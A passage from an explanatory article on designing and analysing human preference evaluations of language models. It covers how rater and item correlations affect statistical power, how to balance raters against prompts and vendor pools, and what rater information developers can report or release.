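Repeated voters could matter because a few votes can change a ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 29 of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed which models ranked highest. The researchers chose those votes for their influence, but one regular visitor could easily cast 29 votes.

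### Choosing a design

The table compares ways to collect 2,000 labels, again assuming a true win rate of 55%, an ICC by item of 0.05 and an ICC by rater of 0.03.

| Raters | Labels per rater | Prompts | Design effect | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 100, with 20 raters each | 4.92 | 53% |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000, with one rater each | 3.97 | 62% |
| 100 | 20 | 100, with 20 raters each | 2.52 | 81% |
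| 100 | 20 | 2,000, with one rater each | 1.57 | 95% |
| 100 | 20 | 1,600 with one rater and 80 with five | 1.61 | 94% |

**More raters with fewer labels each.** Here, using five times as many raters increases power more than using 20 times as many prompts. The cost is that the developer has to recruit and train more people. If adding a rater costs as much as c labels, the best workload is approximately

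labels per rater = √[c(1 − ρ) / ρ]

where ρ is the ICC by rater. If training costs as much as 30 labels, the best workload is about 31 labels at an ICC of 0.03 and 16 at an ICC of 0.1. The story study paid seven students $100 each to judge 60 pairs. For the same $700, 35 students could have judged 12 pairs each, but the researchers would have had to train all 35. The formula also gives the best number of raters per prompt if c is the cost of a new prompt and ρ is the ICC by item. When a prompt costs half as much as a label and the ICC is 0.05, the answer is about three.

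*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) compared systems that generate speech in Indian languages and found that their ranking became stable with 100 to 200 raters, though small differences in score remained uncertain. The study compared smaller groups of its raters with the full group, so it would not have detected a bias that all the raters shared.

Some prompts need more than one rater, because otherwise nobody can check whether raters make the same mistakes. In the last row of the table, 80 randomly chosen prompts have five raters each, which yields 800 pairs of labels on the same prompt and lowers power by only one percentage point. Kovuru and Jannu's design similarly sends a random share of comparisons to three judges. This much overlap is enough to estimate an average correlation, but not to find out which raters think alike, because 100 raters form 4,950 pairs. Comparing every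 pair would require a set of prompts that everyone labels, and even 50 such prompts would take 5,000 labels.

**Several separately recruited pools.** Suppose each vendor's raters share a leaning that typically moves the win rate by 2.2 percentage points, which is an ICC by pool of only 0.002. If all 2,000 labels in the last design came from one vendor, a test that correctly allowed for this leaning would have 48% power. If four vendors supplied 500 labels each, it would have 79% power. In practice, even four vendors would give only a rough estimate of the leaning. Each vendor would also need a separate contract, training programme and quality check. This expense is worthwhile only if the pools differ in the habits that matter, as relabelling by a second pool also shows.

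### Analysing and releasing the labels

If a conclusion is meant to hold for new raters, the analyst should resample raters, and the same applies to items and to groups of related items. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), 1,200 comparisons of four AI models' research proposals came from 200 shared contexts. Resampling whole contexts instead of single comparisons widened the confidence intervals by 11–27% but didn't change the ranking. *Video2World* (2026) resampled source videos but not raters, so it presents its intervals as applying only to that group of raters. The study also gave each of its 12 raters one hidden repeat, and only eight gave the same answer again. Each repeat requires one extra label, and repeats show how much of the disagreement between raters could come from individual inconsistency.

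For a simple win rate, the analyst can allow for both raters and items without resampling:

1. Subtract the average from every label.
2. Add up the results for each rater, square each rater's total, and divide the sum of the squares by N², where N is now the number of labels. This gives a variance that allows for repeated raters.
3. Do the same with the labels grouped by item.
4. Add the two variances and subtract the variance calculated with every label as its own group, which both of them include.

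A crossed random-effects model is an alternative, but either method needs a reasonable number of raters. For rankings, Kovuru and Jannu publish no interval unless there are more judges than parameters, so three judges would be too few for five systems, even with 211 votes. Intervals based on only a few more judges than this minimum are often still too narrow.

Analysing one dataset this way takes little computing, although Pandita and colleagues' full simulations took 12 to 18 hours per dataset. The bigger drawback for a developer is having fewer differences to announce, as in the story study.

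Outside researchers can repeat this analysis only if the developer releases a stable code for each rater. Pandita and colleagues found only three suitable datasets for their study of repeated raters, and say that public datasets often omit these codes. The codes take almost no space to store, but they create a privacy risk because they link all of a person's answers, so someone who recognised one answer could learn the rest. A developer can reduce this risk by using new random codes for each dataset and giving only approved researchers access to sensitive details.

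Even without releasing the codes, a developer can report:

- the numbers of raters and items, and how unevenly the raters divided the work
- how many raters judged each item, and how the developer assigned them
- which vendors recruited the raters, and what training and instructions they shared
- the ICCs by item, rater and pool, where the data allow an estimate, and which form of the ICC the analyst used
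- whether the confidence intervals allow for raters, items or both
- which raters or labels the developer removed, and why
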